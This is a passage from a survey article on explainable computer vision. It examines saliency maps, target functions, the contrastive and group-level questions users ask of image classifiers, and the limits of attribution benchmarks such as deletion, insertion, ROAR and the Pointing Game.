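# User questions and attribution benchmarks in explainable computer vision

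## Questions, saliency maps and scores: the basic ideas

Explainable computer vision is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the decisions of programs that process images. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign a photo to one of a fixed list of classes. The usual explanation is a saliency map, an image-sized grid of numbers showing how much each pixel or region mattered to the classifier's output. It is displayed as a coloured overlay, with warmer colours where the numbers are higher. Procedures that produce these maps are called attribution methods. Researchers have proposed dozens of them and compare them on benchmarks. Most benchmarks hide the highlighted pixels and measure how far the classifier's score for a single class falls.

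A person looking at the map may have a different question, such as why the classifier labeled the photo a sports car rather than a convertible, or why it labeled the photo a car at all. How relevant a benchmark score is to such questions depends on what the classifier outputs and which of those outputs the map explains.

### What a classifier outputs

The classifiers in question are neural networks. A photo enters as an array of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings come from training on labelled photos, and the last layer produces one number for each class on the list. That raw number is the class's logit. Logits have no fixed scale, so a logit of 8 means little until one knows the others. A final step, the softmax, rescales them all together. With y(A) for the logit of class A and a sum that runs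 over every class k on the list, the softmax probability of A is

p(A) = exp y(A) / Σ exp y(k)

Softmax values lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so people call them probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed, on several vision and language tasks, that the confidences of the networks then in use did not represent true probabilities. When a label's softmax value is 0.60, the chance that the label is right may be quite different from 60%.

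Softmax also makes each class's probability depend on the logits of the other classes. For example, it turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second logit falls from 1 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79, though its own logit has not changed. An image can therefore raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to maximise the score of a class.

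The list of classes also determines which scores a user can explain directly. The standard list, from the ImageNet competition, has 1000 classes. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose them so that none is an ancestor of another in the ImageNet hierarchy. A classifier trained on this list has outputs for sports car and convertible, but none for car. To get an explanation of "car", a user first has to construct a score for it, for example by adding up the outputs for the various kinds of car.

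### Saliency maps and the number they explain

One direct way to find out which parts of a photo mattered is to cover a part and watch the output, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did. If the score for a class drops, the covered part had been raising it.

Simonyan and colleagues obtained a map without covering any part of the image. They computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes when the pixel changes slightly. They took the absolute value and, for colour photos, kept the largest value among the three channels. They justified this by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function can approximate it near a given image. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

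Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of small grids, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks the paper describes, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid, which gives one weight per grid. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the photo. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

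*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) presents a single framework for 26 methods that work by removing parts of the input. It defines each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the observations. Some methods remove pixels by painting them black or grey, while others blur them or fill the gap with generated content. But blurring leaves a large, smooth object such as a mountain mostly intact.

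The behaviour under observation, or target function, is the single number, computed from the classifier's outputs, that the attribution method explains. It could be the logit of class A, the softmax probability of A, or the score of A minus that of B. Covert and colleagues point out that removal can explain virtually any function, but that methods for classifiers with many classes often use only the output for the class of interest. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise allow Grad-CAM to use any differentiable output in place of the class score. The restriction to one class is therefore mostly a habit, and it is easy to miss because the finished saliency map doesn't show which number was explained.

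Changing the target function alone can change the map a great deal. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a chosen output. For a test photo of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate drizzle, the classifier gave 0.47 for ice cream and 0.44 for chocolate sauce. Two runs with identical settings, one for each class, picked out visibly different regions. This is only one photo, and an easy case because it contains two things.

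A harder case is a photo for which the network considers two bird species likely. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments that Wang and Wang had published in 2022, using a network trained to tell bird species apart. They chose photos at random from those on which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. With the same photo, network and attribution method, the maps for the two leading species were much alike when they explained the logits, differing mainly in intensity, but almost complementary when they explained the softmax probabilities. As the formula above shows, p(A) falls whenever a rival's logit rises, so a map of p(A) counts evidence for the rivals against A, and the strongest rival has the most weight. Their heat maps did not look like those in the 2022 paper, presumably because that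 paper omits how Wang and Wang drew them, but the difference between explaining logits and explaining probabilities still appeared.

### Faithfulness

A saliency map can look right without showing what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Authors often conflate the two. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies to saliency maps too. A map that covers a husky will convince most viewers, because they would look at the dog themselves, but the classifier may have relied on the snow behind it.

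Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

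When they wrote, there was no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They thought no explanation could meet a yes-or-no standard, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something, and they argued for degrees of faithfulness instead. Stricter wording is still used, for example in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, which requires an explanation to identify all image regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others.

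In practice, researchers test the pixel ranking that a saliency map implies. If the top-ranked pixels matter, hiding them should change the output. The deletion score uses this idea by tracking one class's probability as the tester hides the most salient pixels. The result depends on the method of hiding pixels and the patch size. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that it depends on whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

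That last item is a choice of target function. All of these definitions have a gap here, because they are worded as if there were only one "output" or "reasoning". A map that shows what separates sports cars from convertibles may well leave out the wheels, which both have. If the wheels contribute heavily to the sports car score, the map is unfaithful to that score but can still be entirely faithful to the difference between the two scores.

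### Two axes for sorting questions

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proposed a scheme called Reference-Frame × Granularity (RFxG) to make the intended question explicit, along with four matching metrics. The reference frame is what the explanation is relative to. A pointwise question has the form "Why class A?", while a contrastive question, "Why class A rather than class B?", adds an alternative, class B, called the foil. Granularity is the breadth of the category, which can be a single class such as husky or a group of classes such as dogs.

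The two axes give four combinations, and Elisha and colleagues add a mixed case that contrasts one class with the rest of its group. They provide a target function for each case and use these functions to adapt existing attribution methods.

| Question | Reference frame | Granularity | Target function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car? | pointwise | class | score of sports car |
| Why a car? | pointwise | group | sum of the scores of all car classes |
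| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | contrastive | class | score of sports car minus score of convertible |
| Why a car and not a truck? | contrastive | group | sum for cars minus sum for trucks |
| Why a sports car and not other cars? | contrastive | class against group | score of sports car minus sum for the other cars |

They argue for keeping the rows apart because the same highlighted region can be a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. Fur texture may well distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu, but it does little to explain why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question the map addresses can easily misread it.

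The table has no row for some questions, such as whether a user should trust the classifier on a particular photo. That question is at most partly about the evidence for a class, and no combination of class scores in the table is an obvious target function for it.

### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They describe a photo of a sports car in three states: intact, with the car's body hidden, and with its roofline hidden. The last column gives the remaining probability, since softmax probabilities sum to one.

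| State of the photo | Sports car | Convertible | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Body hidden | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Roofline hidden | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

### The claim of a mismatch

Elisha and colleagues write that "current benchmarks cannot validate whether an explanation aligns with the user's intended question". A benchmark that tracks only class A records how much probability A lost, but not which class gained it. Two maps could therefore earn the same score even if one marked what separates A from class B and the other marked what A and B have in common.

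A softmax probability depends on the scores of all the classes. When p(B) rises, p(A) tends to fall, so a benchmark that tracks p(A) picks up some of the contrast with B, although it has no way to separate that contrast from everything else that lowers p(A). The formula alone therefore does not justify the word "cannot" in the claim.

The claim also combines three statements, any of which could be false even if the others are true. One is that people want to ask about comparisons and broader categories, and seldom just "Why this class?" Elisha and colleagues take this as a premise, based on earlier work about how humans explain things, and did not survey users themselves.

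Another claim is that current benchmarks measure the pointwise, single-class case and little else. "Current benchmarks" is too broad, because the same paper discusses several contrastive metrics that already existed and criticises their design. The claim is more defensible for the standard tests that most papers report.

The remaining question, and the most important one in practice, is whether the difference changes any conclusion. Suppose people do ask contrastive questions and the standard benchmarks ignore them. If the same attribution method wins on both the single-class test and the contrastive one, a developer would choose that method using either test. The mismatch matters only if the ranking of methods changes with the question, or if people do worse with a map that explains the wrong number.

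## What people ask of image classifiers

Elisha and colleagues rely on a theory from philosophy and psychology for their premise that users "rarely ask only" why a classifier chose its class. Several research groups have tried to find out what people do ask of AI systems, but they obtained the questions in quite different ways, and few of the systems were image classifiers.

### The theory of contrastive questions

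In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the fact that only some of an event's causes explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Which cause explains an event can also depend on who is asking. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization may point to the government's failure to store enough food. Lipton argues that they have different questions in mind. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India and not some other country.

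Lipton concludes that many why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?", and that to answer one, a person has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. This is his difference condition. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis and Jones didn't. If both men had syphilis, it doesn't explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

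Lipton prefers this condition to an earlier proposal by David Lewis, who asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford. Similarly, a rear spoiler might raise only a classifier's sports car score, but it doesn't explain why sports car beat convertible if a folded roof raises the convertible score just as much.

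The difference condition is easy to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients or two countries. A question about a classifier usually involves one photo and two labels. It is more like Lipton's example of asking why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, where he leaves open how to define a difference. He also leaves open what to do when several differences work against each other, as they normally do in a photo with thousands of pixels. Subtracting one class's score from the other's, as Elisha and colleagues do, is a reasonable solution, but the philosophical argument does not require this method.

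Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for an audience of computer scientists. The first of his four main findings is that people ask why P happened instead of Q, even when they do not mention Q. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could want to know why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth, rather than Michael, opened it. Listeners are good at inferring this alternative, called the foil, from wording and tone, and the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was just as good a reason to do that.

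Miller gives two reasons to expect contrastive questions. People tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them, and what they had expected instead supplies the foil. Contrastive answers are also easier to give. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. It can explain why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider by mentioning only the six legs. To explain the label without an alternative, it would also have to cover the eyes, the wings and whether there is a stinger.

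Researchers disagree about how far the theory extends. Lipton wrote that many why-questions are contrastive, whereas in Miller's summary all of them are. Miller also reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil, stated or implied. In their view, people ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something unexpected happens. If they are right, the mix of questions about a classifier depends on how often it surprises its users. They also describe contrasts that have no row in RFxG. For example, a user may want to know why one photo was labeled husky and a similar one wolf, or why the label for the same photo has changed since last week.

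When the foil is unspoken, there is also a practical problem, because either the user has to name it or the program has to guess it. If the program treats "Why a husky?" as "Why a husky rather than anything else?", a full answer would have to list every cause, an objection Miller takes from Lipton. Lipton adds that such a question is vague, because answering it means imagining how things would have been earlier if the outcome had been different. With the standard ImageNet list, "anything else" covers 999 other classes.

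None of this comes from counting the questions people ask classifiers. Miller's review concerns everyday explanations of particular events, including other people's actions. The strong version of the theory is also hard to test by counting, because its defenders can always say that someone who asks "Why a husky?" has an unspoken foil in mind. The argument supports only one of the two RFxG axes, since it gives no reason to think that people ask about dogs in general as well as about huskies.

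### Questions from designers and researchers

The XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank is a widely cited list of questions about AI systems. To build it, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, first reviewed the available explanation techniques and wrote down questions that those techniques could answer. They took several of its categories from an older study that had crowdsourced questions about software that adapts to its surroundings. They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. Most of the designers picked an AI product whose users they knew well and listed the questions those users would ask before going through cards that showed the bank's categories.

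The interviews yielded 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted the original categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general. They sorted the remaining 24 into five more types, including questions about how the system changes over time and what a technical term means. The table shows the original categories, with invented examples for a photo classifier.

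| Category | Example | What the designers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What photos did the developers train it on? | Prominent when people start to use a system |
| Output | What can I use this label for? | Frequent, mostly about how to make the best use of the output |
| Performance | How often is it right? | Repeatedly at the bottom of the ranking |
| How | What does it rely on in general? | Important to people who check or adjust the system |
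| Why, Why not | Why a husky? Why not a wolf? | Often at the top; users of every product asked |
| What if, How to be that, How to still be this | What if there were no snow? What would change the label to wolf? How much could change before the label did? | Only three questions in all |

The high ranking of Why and Why not looks like good evidence for contrastive questions. The circumstances also fit the theory, since the designers said users naturally ask why after a surprising or abnormal result. Several designers were unhappy with techniques that could answer Why but not Why not. LIME, a popular attribution method, would attribute a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut, but one designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales inventory, wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

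Liao and colleagues put Why and Why not on a single card to save time, so the ranking cannot show which of the two the users cared about. The questions also came from designers at one company, who reported what they remembered users asking or expected them to ask, mostly about software for analytics and decision support. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim a complete analysis of what users need. The categories cover 124 of the designers' 170 questions, but this does not show how often real users ask questions in each category.

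In *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models*, Akula, Todorovic and colleagues (2019) sorted questions more finely, by the contrast each one draws. Their system recognises people, objects and actions in video. Four of their ten question types are why-questions: why X, why X and not Y, why not Y, and why one count and not another, as in "Why does the model think two persons are sitting instead of three?". Three more are objections, such as "I think the person is not sitting", and three are what-if questions. They treat even a plain "Why X?" as short for "Why X rather than not X?", so their scheme assumes that why-questions are contrastive and cannot test that theory.

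The researchers wrote the questions themselves, one of each type for each of 11 categories of action, along with a set of possible answers. They asked 55 students to choose the correct answer to each question. The choices show which answers people prefer to a given question, but not which questions the students would have asked.

Akula and colleagues expected direct evidence, such as sitting having the highest detection score, to satisfy the students when the question was a plain "Why X?". Only 23% of the choices went to direct evidence, while 46.2% went to context, such as a person's sitting pose as the reason for reporting a chair that is out of sight. When the question named an alternative, the two were almost level, with 36.5% for direct evidence and 34.6% for context. This modestly supports the idea that naming an alternative changes the answer people want.

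The rest of the results are harder to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, most students prefer common-sense answers when the question is "Why not Y?", but in the table common sense gets 3.8% for that question and counterfactual answers, which dispute the user's premise, get 50.1%. The same conflict occurs for five other question types. Swapped labels on the common-sense and counterfactual columns would explain all six conflicts, but nothing in the paper confirms that this happened. A swap would not affect the figures for direct evidence and context.

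### What users of a bird app wanted

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) spent about an hour interviewing each of 20 people who use Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. They chose participants ranging from novices to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it. They recruited through birding and AI channels online, so keen users were probably over-represented.

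The interview included a survey based on the Question Bank. Participants marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about. For every question, most or all participants indicated that they could answer it, were curious about it, or both. This suggests they wanted to know everything about the app's AI.

But when the interviewers asked how much effort participants would make to find out, ten said they would not go far out of their way. Some would read documentation if it was easy to find, or listen to a podcast. Most of those willing to do more developed AI systems at work, and one of them wanted to get some data and experiment with it. A few others were exceptionally interested in birds and wanted to know how the app handled difficult cases, such as mockingbirds that imitate other species.

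When asked how they used the app, participants made more practical requests. Eight wanted the app to display its confidence so they would know when to rely on it. Six wanted a general idea of what it could and could not do. Four wanted more detail in the output, such as which part of a recording contained a particular species, so they could check the answer. They made these requests before the interviewers had shown them any example explanations, so it is less likely that the examples suggested the ideas.

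The wish for confidence scores conflicts with what Liao and colleagues heard from designers, who repeatedly dismissed such scores because users struggle to tell what a percentage means for their own decision. The two groups may have been thinking of different people, since Merlin's users face low stakes and make the final decision themselves. Either way, a raw softmax value would be a poor response to the request because it is not a true probability. Miller also found that people prefer causes to probabilities in an explanation. That does not contradict the Merlin interviews, since these participants wanted the scores to judge whether to believe the label, not to learn why the app chose it.

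One participant, a beginner at birding, wanted the app to give a broader answer when its confidence in the species was low, for example that the bird is in the wren family. Of the requests Kim and colleagues describe, this comes closest to the granularity axis of RFxG, but the participant was asking for a coarser label, not for an explanation of why the bird was a wren.

The interviewers then showed three real identifications from the app, one correct and two wrong, with explanations in four styles. They had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew the explanations themselves and told the participants so. Heat maps (saliency maps) had the most mixed reception. Some participants found them intuitive, and some thought they helped show how the app had gone wrong. Ten of the 20 called them too coarse or uninformative, and a common remark was that the map just highlighted the bird. Three complained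 that it did not answer the "why" question at all. One of these accepted that the red region was important but wanted to know why.

Fourteen participants liked a different style best, one that puts boxes around parts of the bird and matches each to a similar part of a training photo. They compared this to the way birders teach each other, by pointing to a few distinctive marks. The preference agrees with another of Miller's findings, that people expect an explanation to give only one or two of the causes. The interviewers had drawn the heat maps, so the complaint about coarseness is partly about their drawings, though the grid behind a Grad-CAM map is coarse too.

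One participant, who had a strong background in both birds and AI, read a pointwise heat map as a contrastive one. The app had labelled a marsh wren as a house wren, and the participant said that the map helped to show why. It did not highlight the features that separate wren species, such as the white eyebrow that the marsh wren has and the house wren lacks. The participant took the map to show how the app told the two species apart, but the caption presented the red regions as evidence for house wren, which makes the map pointwise.

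With a real classifier, that reading could easily be wrong. Suppose the network had detected the eyebrow and counted it against house wren, but other features outweighed it. A map that shows only positive evidence for house wren, as a Grad-CAM map does, would still leave out the eyebrow. The viewer would conclude that the network had missed it, when the map could not show evidence against house wren. Elisha and colleagues warn about this kind of misreading, and it came from one of the most knowledgeable people in the group.

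Fourteen participants said they wanted to use explanations to learn to identify birds without the app. Only half as many mentioned deciding when to trust it. Someone who wants to learn birds needs to know what separates similar species, so this goal indirectly supports contrastive explanations. Four participants wanted to learn how to give the app better photos and recordings, and one asked how to change a photo so that the app would understand it better. This is close to "How to be that" in the Question Bank, a kind of question that had hardly come up in the interviews at IBM.

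### Questions that come up during work

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, recorded people's questions during a task instead of asking them to recall or imagine questions in an interview. They gave 12 art historians a tool called imgs.ai, which searches museum collections for images that resemble a chosen one. Each participant thought aloud while spending about 25 minutes on a search related to their current research. The researchers did not encourage anyone to talk about explanations.

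Three of the researchers then compared the transcripts with the 49 questions in the latest version of the bank and added 11 that it lacked. Most of these are about using the tool: what it can do, what a button is for, how a setting affects the results, which museum a picture comes from, or how many pictures the tool can recommend. Participants also wondered whether the tool learned from their searches, and often asked who had made it. Sipos and colleagues created a new category for questions about the interface, which they argue belong in the bank even though they have little to do with how the AI works internally.

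One of the new questions does ask for a reason. Participants were confused when the tool displayed pictures before they had entered anything, and they wanted to know how it had chosen those pictures. This fits the view that people ask why when something unexpected happens.

None of the 11 questions compares two classes, but this is only weak evidence that users don't ask contrastive questions. The list includes only questions missing from the question bank, which already covered "Why not". A search tool also returns a row of pictures instead of a label, so users have little reason to ask why it chose one class over another. The count of 11 depends on interpretation, because the researchers had to decide which question each remark expressed, and the same remark often fitted both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?".

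Kim and colleagues summarise four earlier studies of clinicians, who have more at stake than birdwatchers. In one, Cai and colleagues gave pathologists a prototype that retrieves similar medical images and has tools for refining the search. The pathologists often also used these tools to try to work out how the search algorithm behaved and whether a bad result was the system's mistake or their own. In another study by Cai and colleagues, clinicians who tried a prototype that assists with cancer diagnosis wanted to know what it was designed for and what its limits were, as well as the reasons for individual outputs.

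The remaining two studies concern risk prediction. Tonekaboni and colleagues gave clinicians hypothetical scenarios and found that the clinicians wanted to know which features the model used. Elish and Watkins recorded the kinds of questions that physicians asked the nurses who monitored Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Their study comes closest of the four to a record of spontaneous questions about a system in real use, but Sepsis Watch does not classify images.

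Liao and colleagues heard something similar from designers of medical software. One, who worked on a medical imaging system, stressed that users need to know the ways it fails. Another said that doctors dislike explanations that only recount how the system reached its recommendation. In this designer's view, doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around the decision. These are again designers' accounts of doctors, and designers may notice complaints more readily than satisfaction.

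### How prompting changes the answers

People showed more interest in explanations of single predictions when a researcher had introduced the idea. The clearest case comes from the Merlin interviews, where one participant said the survey's questions about why, why not and what if would never have occurred to them. Later, when shown a heat map, the same person said they would trust an answer more if the app was "looking at the right things". Three other participants became more curious during the interview, and Kim and colleagues inferred that these three had not been very curious about the AI in ordinary use.

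Users may not ask for an explanation during a task because they do not know that it exists, though a sceptic could also conclude that interviewers create the demand they report. Liao and colleagues point out that awareness of a new kind of explanation can change what users want, and only 37.5% of the products in their interviews explained individual decisions. Someone who has only ever seen a single heat map is unlikely to ask for one that compares two classes. So neither silence during a task nor ticks on a survey are good evidence of whether users need an explanation.

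The same caution applies to what-if questions. Designers could recall only three, which suggests that people rarely ask them. But two of the Merlin users had run what-if tests of their own, trimming a recording or removing the location to see how the answer changed. Others had played the app non-bird sounds to see whether they could fool it. People who can test something themselves may see no need to ask about it, so studies that collect only spoken questions will miss what these people want to know.

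The best-documented questions are about reliance: what the system can do, when it fails and whether to believe it this time. Designers, birdwatchers and clinicians all raised them, and the Merlin users did so before seeing any explanation. Performance ranked low in the IBM interviews, where designers doubted that accuracy figures would mean much to users, but they still thought users needed to know the system's limits and whether it performed well enough for their purpose. RFxG has no row for these questions.

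There is also fairly good evidence that users ask why after a surprising result, although it comes mainly from designers. The idea that users have a particular foil in mind is mostly inferred from the theory of explanation, with some support from individual remarks like the one about the wren's eyebrow. The inference is plausible when a classifier confuses similar species or cars, because a user who notices the mistake already knows the right label. Group-level questions have the least evidence. A beginner's wish for the answer "wren" is some reason to offer broader labels, but it is little evidence that users want to know why a husky was labeled a dog.

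## What the standard benchmarks measure

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) describes three common ways to evaluate attribution methods: asking people what they think of the saliency maps, measuring how well people perform with them, and calculating a score mathematically. Benchmarks usually calculate a score, because a program can then compare many methods on thousands of photos without recruiting anyone.

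### The deletion test

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised the deletion test. For one photo and one saliency map, the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on the intact photo and record the probability of one class, usually the class it predicts.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest value on the map to the lowest.
3. Set a small batch of the top-ranked pixels to a constant value, such as zero.
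4. Run the classifier on the altered photo and record the probability of the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch until every pixel is gone.
6. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

That area is the deletion score. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability falls early and the area is small. The test therefore measures how quickly the classifier's confidence in this label falls as the pixels with the highest values on the map are removed.

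The same paper proposes an attribution method, also called RISE. It hides random parts of the photo thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class with a high probability. On ImageNet photos with ResNet50, a standard network, RISE had an average deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have had an advantage over Grad-CAM because it explains the softmax probability, which the test also tracks, while Grad-CAM normally explains a logit.

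### Scoring the sports car

In the invented example, hiding the body lowers the probability of "sports car" by 0.50, and hiding the roofline lowers it by 0.35. A map that ranks the body first therefore gets a better score on a deletion test.

The size of the advantage depends on how much of the photo the two parts cover. Suppose each covers a tenth of it, and two maps differ only in which part they rank first. Their curves then differ only around the point where one part is hidden and the other is still visible. If the tester joins the recorded points with straight lines, the areas under the curves differ by 0.015, about the same as RISE's average lead over LIME.

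The deletion score does not use the other columns of the table. When the body disappears, convertible loses probability too, and other classes gain 0.75. When the roofline disappears, all of the lost probability goes to convertible, which becomes the top class. A user who wants to know why the label was not convertible needs to know about the roofline, but the test gives the worse score to the map that ranks the roofline first. The score also does not help a user who asks why the photo shows a car at all, because it does not distinguish a photo that now looks like another car from one that no longer looks like a car.

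The result also depends on which class the tester tracks. Suppose the photo really shows a convertible and the tester tracks the correct class instead of the predicted one. Hiding the body now lowers the tracked probability from 0.30 to 0.05, while hiding the roofline raises it to 0.65. The body is still the better region to rank first, but the roofline, previously a good second choice, now makes the score worse.

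The choice between explaining the predicted class and the correct class matters most for a classifier that is often wrong. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a breast MRI study, used a classifier with an accuracy of 0.57, so the two classes differed for about 43% of scans, but it did not compare the two options.

### Showing pixels instead of hiding them

The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photo and restores the sharp pixels in the order given by the map, highest values first. The tester again records the probability of one class and calculates the area under the curve, but here a larger area is better. The test measures how soon the classifier assigns that class a high probability as the pixels are restored.

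Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred photo, which avoids most of the sharp, misleading edges that appear when pixels are added to a plain background. If those pixels happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the picture a balloon. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can often make up for a small blurred patch using the area around it. The drawback is that a constant colour adds edges that were not in the photo.

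According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while the insertion test favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information early. In the paper's comparison, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because its first steps stay close to the original photo, while insertion starts with an image that is nothing like it. Although both tests are about a single class, a developer could choose a different method depending on which one they ran.

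Average Drop and Average Increase are simpler versions of the same idea. The tester multiplies the photo by the map, which darkens pixels with low map values, and runs the classifier once on the result. Average Drop is the average percentage by which the class's score falls, counting any rise as zero. Average Increase is the percentage of photos for which the score rises. Both test whether the highlighted part of the photo is enough for the classifier to assign the label.

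### Retraining after removal

A photo with missing pixels is unlike anything the classifier saw during training, so the classifier's confidence may fall even if those pixels contained nothing important. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which replaces the classifier with one trained on photos with missing pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the tester making a saliency map for every training photo, removing the pixels with the highest values, and training a new network with the same structure and starting weights on what is left. The more the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method is judged to be.

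ROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels contain information that a network needs to tell the classes apart. The result depends partly on the photos. Suppose the original classifier recognised huskies only by the snow behind them. A map that highlighted the snow would be faithful, but a new network trained on photos with the snow removed could learn to recognise the dogs' faces and still be accurate. The faithful map would then get a poor score.

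ROAR is an exception to the claim that standard benchmarks measure only the pointwise case, because it measures the retrained network's accuracy instead of the score of a single class. Accuracy falls whenever the network confuses any two classes, including sports cars and convertibles. But it is averaged over all the classes, so it does not show which confusions became more common. ROAR also scores a whole attribution method rather than individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason and because retraining takes so much computing power.

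Retraining did not settle how to fill the holes left by removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that Hooker and colleagues found several attribution methods performing close to a random ranking, but later work showed that a fixed fill colour could distort such results. This led to ROAD (Remove And Debias), which fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels and uses the original classifier instead of a retrained one. ROAD removes the most important pixels in one run and the least important in another, then compares the classifier's confidence after each.

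### Comparing the map with the object

Localization tests measure whether the map highlights the object that a person would point to. They compare the map with a region that a person has marked, usually a box around the object. In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest value is inside the box, and the final score is the average of the hit percentages for each class. Other tests measure the overlap between the highlighted region and the marked one, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

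How well a saliency map overlaps a box or outline drawn around an object may have little to do with its faithfulness to the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. A map that includes the road is right about the classifier, but scoring it against a box around the car treats the road as a mistake. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports real cases of this in programs that locate objects in photos, which used ski poles as evidence for skis and a tap as evidence for a sink. A map can also overlap poorly because it leaves out parts of the object that the classifier did not need. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) points out that saliency maps emphasise the parts that distinguish a class, while an object outline covers the whole object.

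The Pointing Game would not distinguish between the two maps for the sports car, because the body and the roofline are both inside the box and either one counts as a hit. The test can check whether a map is specific to its class when the objects are in different places, such as a cat and a dog in the same photo, but not when the two classes are alternative labels for the same object.

More recent benchmarks have kept this limitation. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains eight sets of images with marked regions, including X-rays of luggage, CT scans and photos of pets. The pet photos show 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and the reference explanation is the outline of the whole animal. That outline is the same whether a user asks why the animal is a particular breed, why it is not a similar breed, or why it is a dog.

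### How reliable the scores are

A user may well want to know only why the classifier chose class A. Even then, the benchmark result can depend on test details unrelated to that question.

Tomsett and colleagues examined three scores using a small network that sorts tiny photos into ten classes. One score removes the most relevant pixels first, like the deletion test, and rewards a large fall in the predicted class's probability. Another removes the least relevant pixels first and rewards a small fall. The third removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's value on the map with the resulting change in probability. The researchers applied these scores to four attribution methods and to an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photo without using the classifier.

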